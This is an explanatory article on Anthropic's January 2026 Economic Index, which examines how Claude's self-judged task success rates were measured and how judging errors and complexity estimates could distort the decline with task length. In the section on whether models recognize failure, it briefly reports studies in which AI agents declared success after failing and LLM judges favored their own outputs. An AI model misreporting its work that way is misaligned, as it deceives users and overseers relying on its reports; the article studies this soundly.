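# Claude's task success rates by complexity in Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

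## What did Anthropic measure in November 2025?

In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its first estimates of how often Claude succeeds at its tasks. In one week of November 2025, Claude judged that it had completed the task in about 67% of conversations in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and in about 49% of records from the API, the interface through which software calls Claude. Success rates fell steeply on the API and gradually in chat as tasks grew longer or needed more schooling.

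The estimates come from *Economic primitives*, the fourth report in the Economic Index, a series on how people and firms use Claude. Anthropic (2026) published the report on 15 January.

### The Economic Index before 2026

Anthropic (2025) launched the series in February 2025 with *The Anthropic Economic Index*. The accompanying research paper by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, drew on the idea from labor economics that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that a new technology may take over some of them, assist with others and leave the rest alone. So the team sorted a million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 by the kind of work they involved. Computing and mathematical work, mostly programming, made up 37.2% of them, and arts and media, mostly writing and editing, made up another 10.3%. About 36% of occupations showed some use of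 Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in at least three quarters.

Handa and colleagues also looked at how people worked with Claude. They classed 57% of conversations as augmentation, where a person learns from Claude, revises a draft with it, or has it check their work. The other 43% were automation, where the person hands the task to Claude.

In March, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic (2025) repeated the exercise in *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* and found larger shares of coding, education and science. Its September report added comparisons between countries and between US states, and included API customers for the first time. That report found that use per person closely followed income across countries. It also found that "directive" conversations, in which the user gives an instruction and takes the result with little discussion, had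 risen from 27% to 39% of Claude.ai use. By November that share had fallen to 32%.

These counts did not measure whether Claude had done the work. A conversation about writing a program counted equally toward programming whether or not the program worked. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what users did with Claude's answers, such as whether they pasted the code, checked the facts or threw the draft away. They also could not tell hard requests from easy ones, so the method might classify a request for a basic omelette recipe as a chef's work.

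In its fourth report, Anthropic gives two reasons why success matters to economists. It affects whether AI can automate a task at all, and it affects the cost, because failed tasks have to be tried again. As a rough estimate of the second effect, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 67% rate would mean about one and a half attempts per finished task, and a 49% rate about two. The real cost is probably higher, because Claude is more likely than average to fail at a task it has already failed once, and somebody has to notice the failure first.

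The January figures were Anthropic's first systematic estimate of Claude's success in real use, on tasks that users had chosen for their own purposes. Researchers had for years measured AI success on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had charted how success declines as test tasks get longer. Anthropic had also estimated how much time Claude saves, using 100,000 conversations in the autumn of 2025, but that estimate did not account for failures.

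### Two samples from one week

Anthropic drew two random samples of a million records each, both from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work in them, according to *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, the summary Anthropic (2026) published alongside the report. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, just after the sampling week, so the success rates don't show what later models can do.

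The first sample covers Claude.ai accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Each record is a whole conversation, so it can include a wrong answer from Claude, the user's correction and the version that finally worked. A person who started ten conversations that week could appear ten times. Anthropic's earlier checks suggest that this has little effect, since sampling evenly across users gave similar results.

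The second sample covers API traffic that customers sent directly to Anthropic. Each record is one prompt and one response. Because API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, a record may come from the middle of a longer session. If a programming tool calls Claude forty times while fixing one bug, any one of those exchanges could be sampled alone, and it might not show whether the bug was fixed. A "success" on the API is therefore the success of a single step, or of a task small enough to fit in one exchange.

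Anthropic calls the two sets consumer and enterprise data. These labels are approximate, since Claude classified 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal, and 74% of the API records as work. Programming and related tasks were the largest group in both sets, at about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the API records.

### From transcripts to tasks

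To draw conclusions about jobs, Anthropic uses a common list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by the tasks its workers perform. O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, and the most common one in both samples was "modifying software to correct errors."

When Handa and colleagues developed the method for matching conversations to tasks for the first report, the full list of 19,530 task statements did not fit into a single prompt. So they had Claude arrange the statements into a tree, with 474 broader groups above them and 12 very broad ones at the top. For each conversation, Claude first checks whether it might involve any occupational task. It then picks the best of the 12 branches, the best group within that branch, and finally a single task. The team also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, which changed little.

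The researchers checked 150 of these assignments by hand and judged the top-level choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases and the final task acceptable in 86%. Those checks used an earlier model and conversations on which users had sent feedback, so the error rate in the November 2025 data could be higher or lower. Such errors tend to make the differences between tasks look smaller than they are.

A match shows what kind of work a conversation resembles, not who the user is. For example, someone planning their own meals may be counted under a dietitian's task.

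Because records are matched to O*NET tasks, Anthropic's main charts are built from task averages. For each task, Anthropic compares the success rate across all matched records with the average length or difficulty of those records. To reduce noise, it keeps only tasks with at least 100 conversations, then gathers them into 20 equal groups for plotting. A downward slope means that kinds of work that take longer on average succeed less often on average. The charts do not test whether long jobs fail more often than short ones within one kind of work, such as debugging, though that may well be true.

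### Reading a million conversations without reading them

Nobody at Anthropic read the two million records, because the company analyzed them with a tool called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the tool in *Clio* (2024), and an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) records that it was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the plainest account of how it works. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for every transcript in the sample. The tool counts answers that are numbers or choices from a list. It groups similar free-text answers, such as those to "what task is the user working on?", and Claude writes a short description of each group. The researchers see the counts and descriptions but not the conversations.

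The tool drops small groups of conversations because they could still reveal someone's identity. In the January 2026 report, each cell of the data, such as one task in one country, had to contain at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. Groups that Claude builds from users' requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. The results therefore leave out rare tasks. The Claude.ai sample still included more than 3,000 different O*NET tasks, though the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations.

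Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics they knew in advance. It identified the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Claude can tell what a conversation is about, but the test did not measure whether Claude can tell that a task succeeded, which is harder. The team also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the resulting groups, though they offer no formal mathematical guarantee of privacy.

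The privacy design also makes the results harder to check. In its August 2026 post on outside access to the tool, Anthropic acknowledged that results depend on how a question is worded, and that mistakes are hard to catch because no one can go back to the conversations. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, speaking of AI companies' usage reports, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic publishes the aggregated data behind the Index, and in 2026 it let three outside groups use the tool to study their own questions, each across about 250,000 conversations. But those conversations dated from April and May 2026, and the groups received only aggregates. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the November 2025 success ratings against the transcripts.

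### The five new measures

Earlier reports had asked Claude mainly what task a conversation involved and whether the user was automating or collaborating. The fourth added nine questions, which Anthropic groups into five "economic primitives", its name for simple measures of Claude use that come from putting a set question to Claude about each transcript:

- Task complexity covers how long a competent person would need without AI, how long a person needs with it, and whether the conversation contained more than one task.
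- Human and AI skills covers whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's response.
- Use case separates work, coursework and personal use.
- AI autonomy rates, from 1 to 5, how much of the decision-making the user leaves to Claude. A request to translate a paragraph into French scores low: the user hands over the whole job, but there is little in it to decide.
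- Task success is Claude's assessment of whether Claude completed the task.

Anthropic measured complexity because O*NET's task descriptions are broad. Anthropic notes that under "debugging", Claude might fix one small error in a function or rework an entire codebase, which would have very different effects on the demand for programmers. When it analyzes success, Anthropic gauges difficulty by the estimated time a person would need alone and by the schooling needed to understand the prompt. Schooling falls under the skills measure in the list above, but Anthropic treats it as the report's core measure of complexity.

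The finding about complex tasks rests on three of the nine answers, those on time, schooling and success. All three come from the same model reading the same transcript. If a conversation looks difficult to Claude, it could estimate a longer time and also be less confident that the task was completed. Some of the measured decline in success would then come from how Claude rates conversations.

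## How was success judged?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did most of the work in the two samples, also judged from the transcripts whether that work had succeeded. Nobody surveyed users or tested the finished work, so the success rates of 67% for chat and 49% for the API are based only on the model's judgments.

### From transcripts to a percentage

Anthropic calls a model prompted to judge transcripts a classifier because it sorts each transcript into a category. The January report includes a table of the prompts, and their full wording is in an online appendix. Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, which describes the accompanying dataset, lists task success as a category, like work or coursework, while time, schooling and autonomy are numbers with averages and spreads. The data therefore show how many records received each answer, but include no score for how well Claude did.

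A task's success rate is the share of its conversations that Claude judged successful. If 200 conversations match one O*NET task and Claude judges 120 of them successful, the rate is 60%. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the total number of Claude.ai conversations as 999,875 in the PDF edition of the January report, so the overall rate of 67% means about 670,000 were judged successful. With a sample that large, random variation in which conversations were drawn changes the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The main reason to doubt the figure is error in Claude's judgments, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

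The dataset marks records without a usable answer as "not classified", either because the privacy filter removed them or because Claude could not label them. Within each O*NET task, the percentages add up to 100% with these records included. If Claude judged 120 of the 200 conversations above successful and 60 unsuccessful, and 20 went unclassified, the success rate would be 60% of all conversations but 67% of the classified ones. Anyone reusing the data has to decide which rate to report.

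The choice of categories matters more. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time, prompted a model to choose between three labels: not completed, partially completed and completed. Before choosing, the model had to summarize the user's task in one sentence and explain in another whether the chatbot had completed it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of its programming tool Claude Code, used four labels: succeeded, partially succeeded, failed and no clear goal. About 7.7% of sessions were labeled as having no clear goal, and Anthropic excluded them when it compared success rates.

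If a judge found 55% of tasks complete, 25% partly complete and 20% failed, the success rate would be 55% or 80%, depending on whether partly complete tasks counted as successes. A request with ten parts can be partly done in more ways than a request with one, so success rates will probably fall more steeply with length if the judge requires full completion than if it gives credit for most of the job.

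### How Anthropic tested the classifier

For Claude.ai, Anthropic worked within its privacy restrictions by using a small set of transcripts on which users had sent feedback, which gives the company permission to read them. A human researcher rated these transcripts, and Anthropic compared the ratings with the classifier's. For the API, it used a mix of internal data and artificial examples. It acknowledges that neither source fully represents real traffic. Anthropic drafted several possible measures of each concept, revised some and discarded those that performed badly.

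A simple question about task success agreed better with the human ratings than a detailed one. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A long list of criteria may lead a model to fail work that a person would accept, or to pass work that meets every criterion but doesn't do what the user wanted.

Anthropic also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It kept this only for the two time estimates and the autonomy rating, where it substantially improved performance, so the success classifier answers directly. This makes some sense, because estimating hours benefits from breaking a job into steps, while judging success requires one overall verdict. But checking a long piece of work also takes steps, and a small test set may have contained few transcripts long enough for written reasoning to help.

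The report doesn't give an agreement rate for the success classifier or the number of transcripts the researcher read. It also doesn't specify whether the classifier's mistakes were mostly failures marked as successes or successes marked as failures.

The test set may also be unrepresentative, because people who send feedback probably feel strongly about the answer. Their conversations may contain more obvious successes and failures than usual, so a classifier that does well on them could do worse on ordinary conversations that end without feedback. The human researcher also read the same transcript as Claude. If a spreadsheet formula looked right to both of them but gave the wrong total, their ratings would agree and both would be wrong.

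Human checking also gets harder as tasks get longer. In its Claude Code study, Anthropic acknowledged that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer. It could, however, check its classifier's labels against automatic logs of whether a session added or deleted code. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did show such changes. That confirms the type of work done, which is easier to establish than its quality. The January report describes no comparable log for its success ratings.

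The choice of judge can also affect the success rate, because Anthropic has found that different models can classify the same material differently, though the effects tend to be modest. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, for the classifications in its September 2025 report, but success was a new measure in January, so there was no earlier success rate to compare. If a later report uses a newer judge, part of any change in the success rate may come from the change of judge.

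### What "directional accuracy" allows

Anthropic says its new measures are "directionally accurate", meaning that they tend to be higher when the real quantity is higher. For example, it says that tasks whose prompts need more years of schooling to understand are probably more complex, even if the estimated number of years is off. It says that no measure should be treated as exact, but that several noisy measures together can still be informative.

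If the claim holds for success, it supports comparisons between groups, such as the finding that Claude completes a larger share of simple tasks than of complex ones. It doesn't establish that the true success rate in chat is 67%, how large the difference between groups is, or at what task length success falls to one half. Those figures depend on the measured rates being accurate, as well as on correctly identifying which group has the higher rate.

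Even the direction of a difference between two groups is reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes in both. In the January report, Claude judged 78% of conversations about personal life management successful, against 61% of those about software development. Anthropic attributes the gap to difficulty, because software requests need more specialized knowledge and users are less able to do them alone. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, but failure is also easier to see in programming, where a user whose program crashes often pastes the error message into the chat. A user who receives a poor weekly schedule may ignore it, and the transcript will look like a success.

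As outside evidence for its measures, Anthropic reports that its schooling estimates rise with the actual education of workers in the matching occupations, and that its time estimates correlate with the time people spent on software tasks. Neither comparison tests the success measure, whose published support consists of the small human comparison and Anthropic's general argument that its measures relate to one another in intuitive and consistent ways. That argument is weak evidence here, because a judge that tended to mark hard tasks as failures would produce an intuitive pattern whether or not the failures were real.

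### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains what the user typed and Claude's replies. If Claude writes a program, the classifier may detect a mistake in the code, but the transcript shows whether the program worked only if somebody ran it and the result appears in the conversation. If Claude gives the date of a court ruling, the classifier can check it only against information from its training. As in the earlier reports, the transcripts don't show what the user did with the answer. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe real-world outcomes and can't ask users whether they got what they wanted.

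A user's reaction can be good evidence of whether a task succeeded, as when they write "that fixed it" or ask for the same thing four times. Silence is ambiguous, because people stop writing both when they have what they need and when they give up. Some people also comment more than others. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers on one measure in the Claude Code study, but Anthropic noted that managers may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The API data offers even less evidence of this kind, since the classifier sees a single exchange and no later reaction.

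It can also be unclear what counts as success. A student who asks for help with a physics problem may want the answer or may want to understand the problem, and a correct solution achieves only the first. Other conversations, such as an open-ended chat about a film, have no goal to complete.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an independent project that counts occupational tasks in people's conversations with AI, notes the same limit in its own usage data, which "do not directly measure task completion quality or execution correctness." The project therefore built a separate benchmark that turns O*NET tasks into simulated workplace scenarios and assesses whether an AI agent finishes the workflow, which requires using software tools over several steps. These scenarios aren't real requests like those in Anthropic's Economic Index, but using them means the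 researchers know what a finished task should look like.

### Can language models recognize failure?

The best evidence comes from experiments with an independent record of what happened. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot. A model ended each attempt by calling a function to declare the task over, and the researchers compared its report of success or failure with the actual state of the simulated world. All the models reliably completed the simpler of two tasks, but their results varied on the harder one. Every model that failed at least once reported success after at least one failure, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial.

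Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in every trial, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have noticed a failure. Each model was also assessing an attempt it had just made. In the Economic Index, Anthropic's classifier instead reads a finished transcript afresh, including the user's reactions, which probably makes some failures easier to spot.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as separate judges in *AgentRewardBench*. The models judged whether AI agents had succeeded in 1,302 recorded attempts at tasks on websites, which experts also labeled. No judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that experts had labeled at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed as failures.

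The share of judged successes that are real depends on how often the work fails, so that result does not mean that three in ten of Claude's judged successes were false. Suppose a judge misclassifies 15% of real successes and 15% of real failures. If 30% of attempts truly succeed, about 71% of the attempts it passes are real successes. If 67% truly succeed, the figure for the same judge is 92%. By the same arithmetic, a "success" verdict is less reliable on hard tasks, because more attempts fail and the judge wrongly passes some of them.

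The information a judge has about the task also matters. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that appear to have finished when they have not, varied the information and instructions given to judges. In one version, the judge had to go through the attempt turn by turn before deciding. Another supplied the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and a third included a warning that agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't. For tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the agents wrote no closing message, so the judge worked from the sequence of commands they had sent. One prompt for those tasks included the useful rule that an agent that has only read data can't have completed a task that required changing it.

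By comparison, Anthropic's classifier has an intermediate amount of information. It has the user's request, which shows roughly what the task was, but it has no list of correct actions and no access to the user's files or accounts. If Claude writes "I've updated all twelve entries" and the transcript shows changes to only eleven, a careful reader can catch the mistake, but no reader can catch a mistake in a file that the transcript doesn't show.

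A separate concern is self-preference, a tendency of language models to rate their own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models could often tell their own summaries of news articles from those written by others, and that their preference for their own summaries grew as they were trained to do this better. The study used models older than Sonnet 4.5, and they rated summaries rather than deciding whether a task was finished, so the size of any effect in the Economic Index is unknown. Anthropic could estimate it by having another company's model rate a sample of the same transcripts, but the January report describes no such comparison.

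Claude's gaps in knowledge may distort its judgments more than favoritism does. If Claude misremembers a programming library and invents a function that doesn't exist, it is likely to make the same mistake when it judges the result. Most failures on easy tasks are probably visible to a competent reader, such as an ignored instruction or an answer that stops halfway, but more of the failures on hard tasks will come from things Claude didn't know. Claude would therefore pass a larger share of failures as tasks got harder, and the decline in success would look smaller than it was.

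The error could also go the other way. Hard tasks tend to produce long conversations with false starts and complaints, and a judge might mark a conversation down for these even though the last version worked.

Critics have objected to self-grading in Anthropic's research more generally. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* concerns a different study, in which Claude rated productivity gains on a scale from 1 to 7. Anthropic had disclosed that it redefined the points so that 2 meant no change, because the original scale produced almost only 6s and 7s. The post objects that an unfavorable result would have to get through Claude's own inference, a recalibrated scale and a review with no outside economist. Those details don't apply to the January report, where human ratings guided the choice of classifier and half of all API records were judged failures.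 But the complaint about the lack of outside review does apply, since Anthropic designed the question, chose the test transcripts and assessed the agreement itself.

In the January report, Anthropic claims only directional accuracy for its measures. It adds that outside researchers can test them against events in the labor market, which it describes as the strongest form of validation. For success rates, this test would be slow and indirect, because employment and wages depend on much besides how often Claude finishes a task.

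### How judging errors change the numbers

Two error rates determine how far a reported success rate can stray from the truth. Let *s* be the true success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the judge wrongly rejects, and *f* the share of real failures that it wrongly passes. Then:

reported rate = *s* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the judge mislabels 15% of successes as failures and 15% of failures as successes. On easy tasks, the judge correctly passes 85% of the successes, which is 68% of all easy tasks, and wrongly passes 15% of the failures, which adds 3%, so the measured success rate is 71%. On hard tasks, the measured rate is 42.5% plus 7.5%, or 50%. A true decline of 30 points is therefore measured as 21. Error rates that are the same for every task shrink the differences between success rates but preserve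 their order, as long as the judge does better than chance.

Now suppose the judge passes 40% of the failures on the hard tasks because it can't detect what went wrong. The reported success rate is still 71% for the easy tasks but is now 62.5% for the hard ones, so most of the decline disappears. The table also includes a case where Claude is equally good at both kinds of task but the judge wrongly rejects more successes on the hard ones.

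| Judge's errors | True success, easy and hard tasks | Reported success, easy and hard tasks | Reported decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% | 30 points |
| 15% in each direction | 80%, 50% | 71%, 50% | 21 points |
| As above, but passes 40% of failures on hard tasks | 80%, 50% | 71%, 62.5% | 8.5 points |
| 15% in each direction, but rejects 30% of successes on hard tasks | 80%, 80% | 71%, 59% | 12 points |

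These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be smaller. They illustrate how a gentle measured decline like the one in chat could come from a steep true decline and a lenient judge, or from no true decline and a judge that is harsh on difficult work.

If Anthropic measured the judge's error rates, it could correct for them by solving the same equation for *s*, which means subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing by 1 − *m* − *f*. If the judge rejected 15% of successes and passed 15% of failures, the reported 67% for chat would mean a true rate of about 74%. If it instead passed 40% of failures, the true rate would be 60%.

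To make this correction, Anthropic would need to measure the two kinds of error separately, for short and long tasks, on work whose outcome somebody had checked. A single agreement rate would not be enough. In the lenient example, the judge is right about 85% of the easy tasks and 72.5% of the hard ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would agree with the truth a respectable 79% of the time, even though its ratings would miss more than two thirds of the decline in success.

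## How was the complexity of a task measured?

Claude also estimated how complex each task was. The two main measures were human-only time (the hours a competent professional would need without AI) and the years of schooling needed to understand the user's prompt.

These measures can disagree. Copying 600 receipts into a spreadsheet might take someone all day but requires little schooling. A lawyer's one-line question about a tax treaty might take 19 years of schooling to understand and ten minutes to answer. In a milder example from the Claude.ai averages that Appel and colleagues report, software requests were only slightly longer than the average conversation, but their prompts took 1.6 more years of schooling to understand.

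| Claude's estimates, averaged | All Claude.ai | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time with AI | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Conversations with several tasks | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Schooling needed for the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |

API tasks were shorter, averaging 1.7 hours without AI and 5 minutes with it.

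The table includes two minor measures of complexity. Time with AI barely differs between the groups, so it does little to distinguish simple tasks from complex ones. Anthropic also recorded whether a conversation contained more than one task, because three ten-minute questions in one chat could otherwise be mistaken for a single half-hour task. Only about one conversation in eleven had several tasks, so the effect of such mistakes is limited.

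A few very long tasks can raise an average, so a typical conversation may have involved less work than the 3.1-hour average suggests. If nine requests would each take half an hour and a tenth would take thirty hours, the average is almost three and a half hours. When Anthropic analyzed an earlier sample using the median for each O*NET task, which a few huge projects can't raise much, the overall average was 1.4 hours. The samples and prompts also differed slightly, so the method of averaging may explain only part of the gap.

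### Estimating time from a transcript

That earlier analysis was Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), and the January report uses slightly modified versions of its time prompts. In the November study, Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to complete "the tasks done ...". Claude had to assume that the professional already had the right skills, tools and background information, and it wrote two to five sentences of reasoning before giving a number.

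Claude estimated how many minutes the user spent on the task with AI, based on the number and complexity of their messages and on realistic reading and typing speeds. It could add time for running code or applying suggestions outside the chat.

Human-only time is the time a professional would need to do the task without AI, whoever the user is. A calculus problem that takes a student all evening may count as ten minutes, so the measure can make coursework look easier than it was for the student.

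The phrase "tasks done by the Assistant" is also ambiguous when Claude fails. If a user asks for a 40-page market report and Claude stops after five pages, Claude might estimate the time for only those five. It would then record a failure on a long task as a failure on a short one, and success would appear to fall less steeply with task length than it did. Conversely, if a user asks for the same repair five times, Claude may count all five attempts and record a short task as a long one.

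METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a prompt that tied length to success much more closely. A METR researcher had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in programming sessions. The researcher instructed the model to count only successful work and give failed work zero minutes. This makes sense for measuring time saved, but it would be useless for measuring complexity because every failed task would look short.

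### How accurate are the time estimates?

In November, Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates depended on the wording of the question. It ran several versions of the prompt on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. One version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a worker "competent in the relevant field". Estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Claude's answers are therefore fairly stable, but they could still be wrong.

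Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates against recorded times for 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. A ticket is a short description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Developers had estimated how long each job would take and then logged the time they spent on it. Claude saw only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen similar jobs before.

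Claude ranked the jobs from shortest to longest almost as well as the developers did. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and recorded times, which also reflects how far apart the times are, was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these last two figures shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in the logarithm of recorded time, and the developers' for about 45%. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own, which is fair for the order of the jobs but understates the gap in estimating their length.

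Ten worked examples in the prompt barely helped. The second score rose to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell to 0.39.

Claude also overestimated the time needed for short jobs and underestimated it for long ones, and it tended to overestimate overall. Anthropic concluded that real differences in task length may be larger than those it reports.

Models from other companies make similar errors. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 estimate human working times from task descriptions. On a set of real software problems that people had sorted into four time bands, both models gave estimates in a narrow range and separated the longer bands poorly. On security puzzles with recorded solving times, they got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times. The prompts included reference tasks of different lengths, so the narrow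 range doesn't seem to come simply from a lack of examples.

The ticket test was probably harder than the estimation in the Economic Index. Anthropic told Claude to answer the tickets without explanation, whereas in the Index Claude reasons in writing first and can read the finished work as well as the request. METR got better results in a setting closer to the Index, where GPT-5 read summaries of whole sessions along with the code changes. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.83 with those of METR staff and were usually within a factor of two or three of them, mostly higher. But there were only 34 comparisons, and the staff were also estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

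All of these tests used software or security tasks. There is no comparable test of Claude's time estimates for a lesson plan, a contract or a marketing campaign, although about two thirds of Claude.ai conversations were not about computing or mathematics.

### How accurate are the schooling estimates?

To test the schooling measure, Anthropic averaged Claude's estimates across each occupation's tasks. It compared these averages with the share of workers in the occupation who have at least a bachelor's degree, using US survey data from 2022 and 2023. The averages rose with the share of degree holders, so prompts about the work of highly educated professions tend to need more schooling to understand.

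This supports comparisons between the work of biologists and cashiers, for example, but doesn't test whether Claude can tell an easy biology question from a hard one. Some of the agreement may also come from vocabulary, since a prompt full of technical terms looks advanced even when the request is simple.

Anthropic warns that Claude may somewhat underestimate the schooling needed for many tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) suggests a reason. It calls the measure a "reading level" and notes that prompts are often terse and informal. In its data, Claude's replies needed about a year more schooling to understand than the prompts did. The gap was zero for academic papers and widest when users described something to build, at 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites.

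A request such as "make me an app that swaps shifts between nurses" is easy to read but hard to carry out. A user may also paste in a physics paper and ask for a shorter title, which gives an easy task a high reading level. Both cases blur the relationship between schooling and success, because hard tasks that Claude may fail are counted as simple and easy tasks that it completes are counted as complex.

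Anthropic's data documentation describes the variable as the education "required for the task", but the January report defines it as the education needed to understand the prompt. These definitions differ because someone can understand a request without being able to carry it out, so researchers who reuse the data should follow the report's definition.

### What random errors do to the decline

If Claude's errors in estimating task length are random, they make its success rate appear to fall less with length than it really does, an effect called attenuation bias. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour and half take eight, and Claude succeeds at 70% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. If it puts a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, the group labeled short is three quarters short tasks and one quarter long ones, so its success rate is 62.5%. The group labeled long has a success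 rate of 47.5%. The measured decline is then 15 points, half the true decline of 30.

Compression instead makes the decline look steeper. If Claude also estimates the one-hour group at two hours and the eight-hour group at five, the 15-point decline takes place over three hours rather than seven. That is 5 points per hour, slightly steeper than the true 4.3. In this example the two errors nearly cancel out in the slope, but they still change the task length at which success falls to 50%. A straight line through the true figures reaches 50% at about 5.7 hours, and a line through the measured ones at 4.5.

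Averaging reduces the random error in Claude's time estimates. Each point in Anthropic's analysis draws on O*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations, and averaging 100 estimates with independent errors cuts the typical error to a tenth of that in a single estimate. But it can't correct an error that Claude makes about a whole kind of work. If Claude overestimates the time for most legal research and underestimates it for most database repairs, the averages for those tasks will stay wrong however many conversations Anthropic adds.

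### When one judge rates both length and success

Random error makes any real decline in success on longer tasks look smaller than it is. Using the same judge to rate time and success could also produce a false decline, because the judge may assign both a longer time and a failure to a transcript that looks difficult.

Psychologists documented a similar "halo effect" in human raters a century ago, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, defines a halo as a correlation between one rater's scores beyond what real ability explains. Language models can also have trouble separating qualities. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites an experiment with summaries in which a model's scores for one quality could match the true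 scores for other qualities more closely than the true scores for the quality it was rating.

A common precaution is to have the model judge each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. Anthropic probably did something similar, since it asks for a single number in each of its published prompts for time estimates. Separate questions stop one answer from influencing the next, but they don't help if the transcript misleads the model in the same way each time.

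Suppose every task really takes three hours and Claude succeeds at 67% of them, regardless of how they look. Half of the transcripts look difficult because they are full of technical terms. Claude estimates four hours for these tasks and judges 60% of them successful, while it estimates two hours for the rest and judges 74% successful. The measured success rate would fall 14 points between two-hour and four-hour tasks, although the tasks don't differ in length or in real success.

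Averaging within O*NET tasks probably doesn't remove this effect, because some kinds of work, such as debugging and statistics, look technical in almost every conversation. The bias may also be stronger on the API, where Claude doesn't see the user's later reaction and so has less evidence to correct a first impression.

### Telling the two errors apart

The most useful check would be to keep the success ratings and replace Claude's estimates of task length with an independent measure. If success then declined more steeply with length, random error in Claude's estimates had probably obscured part of the decline. A flatter decline might mean that the same impression of a task had influenced both its success rating and its length estimate, exaggerating the decline, but random errors in the new measure would also flatten it.

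Anthropic dealt with a similar problem elsewhere in the January report, when it estimated how quickly Claude use was evening out across US states. Noise in the earlier usage figures could exaggerate the speed, so Anthropic predicted those figures from each state's mix of occupations, which it had measured separately, and the estimated speed fell. Researchers could likewise predict Claude's estimates from an independent measure of task length, and then compare success with the predictions. This would remove both kinds of error, as long as the independent measure's own errors were unrelated to the success ratings.

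Anthropic could also have one model estimate the task's length from the user's opening request alone and a different model judge success from the full conversation. This would stop a messy ending from making the task look longer. However, the opening request may leave out work that the user adds later. Models from different companies can also have the same tendencies, as Liu and colleagues found with time estimates.

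A more direct test would use artificial transcripts. Researchers could write two versions of a conversation that differed only in whether the final answer worked, and see whether Claude's time estimate changed. They could then keep the answer the same, make the request sound more technical, and see whether Claude became less likely to call the answer a success. This wouldn't require access to private conversations, and Anthropic already used artificial examples to test its API measures.

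*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers report how long realistic tasks take and judge whether AI answers were usable without edits. When tasks took ten times as long, the share of usable answers was about 6.6 percentage points lower. The decline appears even without a language model as judge, so bias from having the same model make both ratings probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in Anthropic's data. But each worker also supplied both ratings, so a halo effect could have contributed to the decline in this study.

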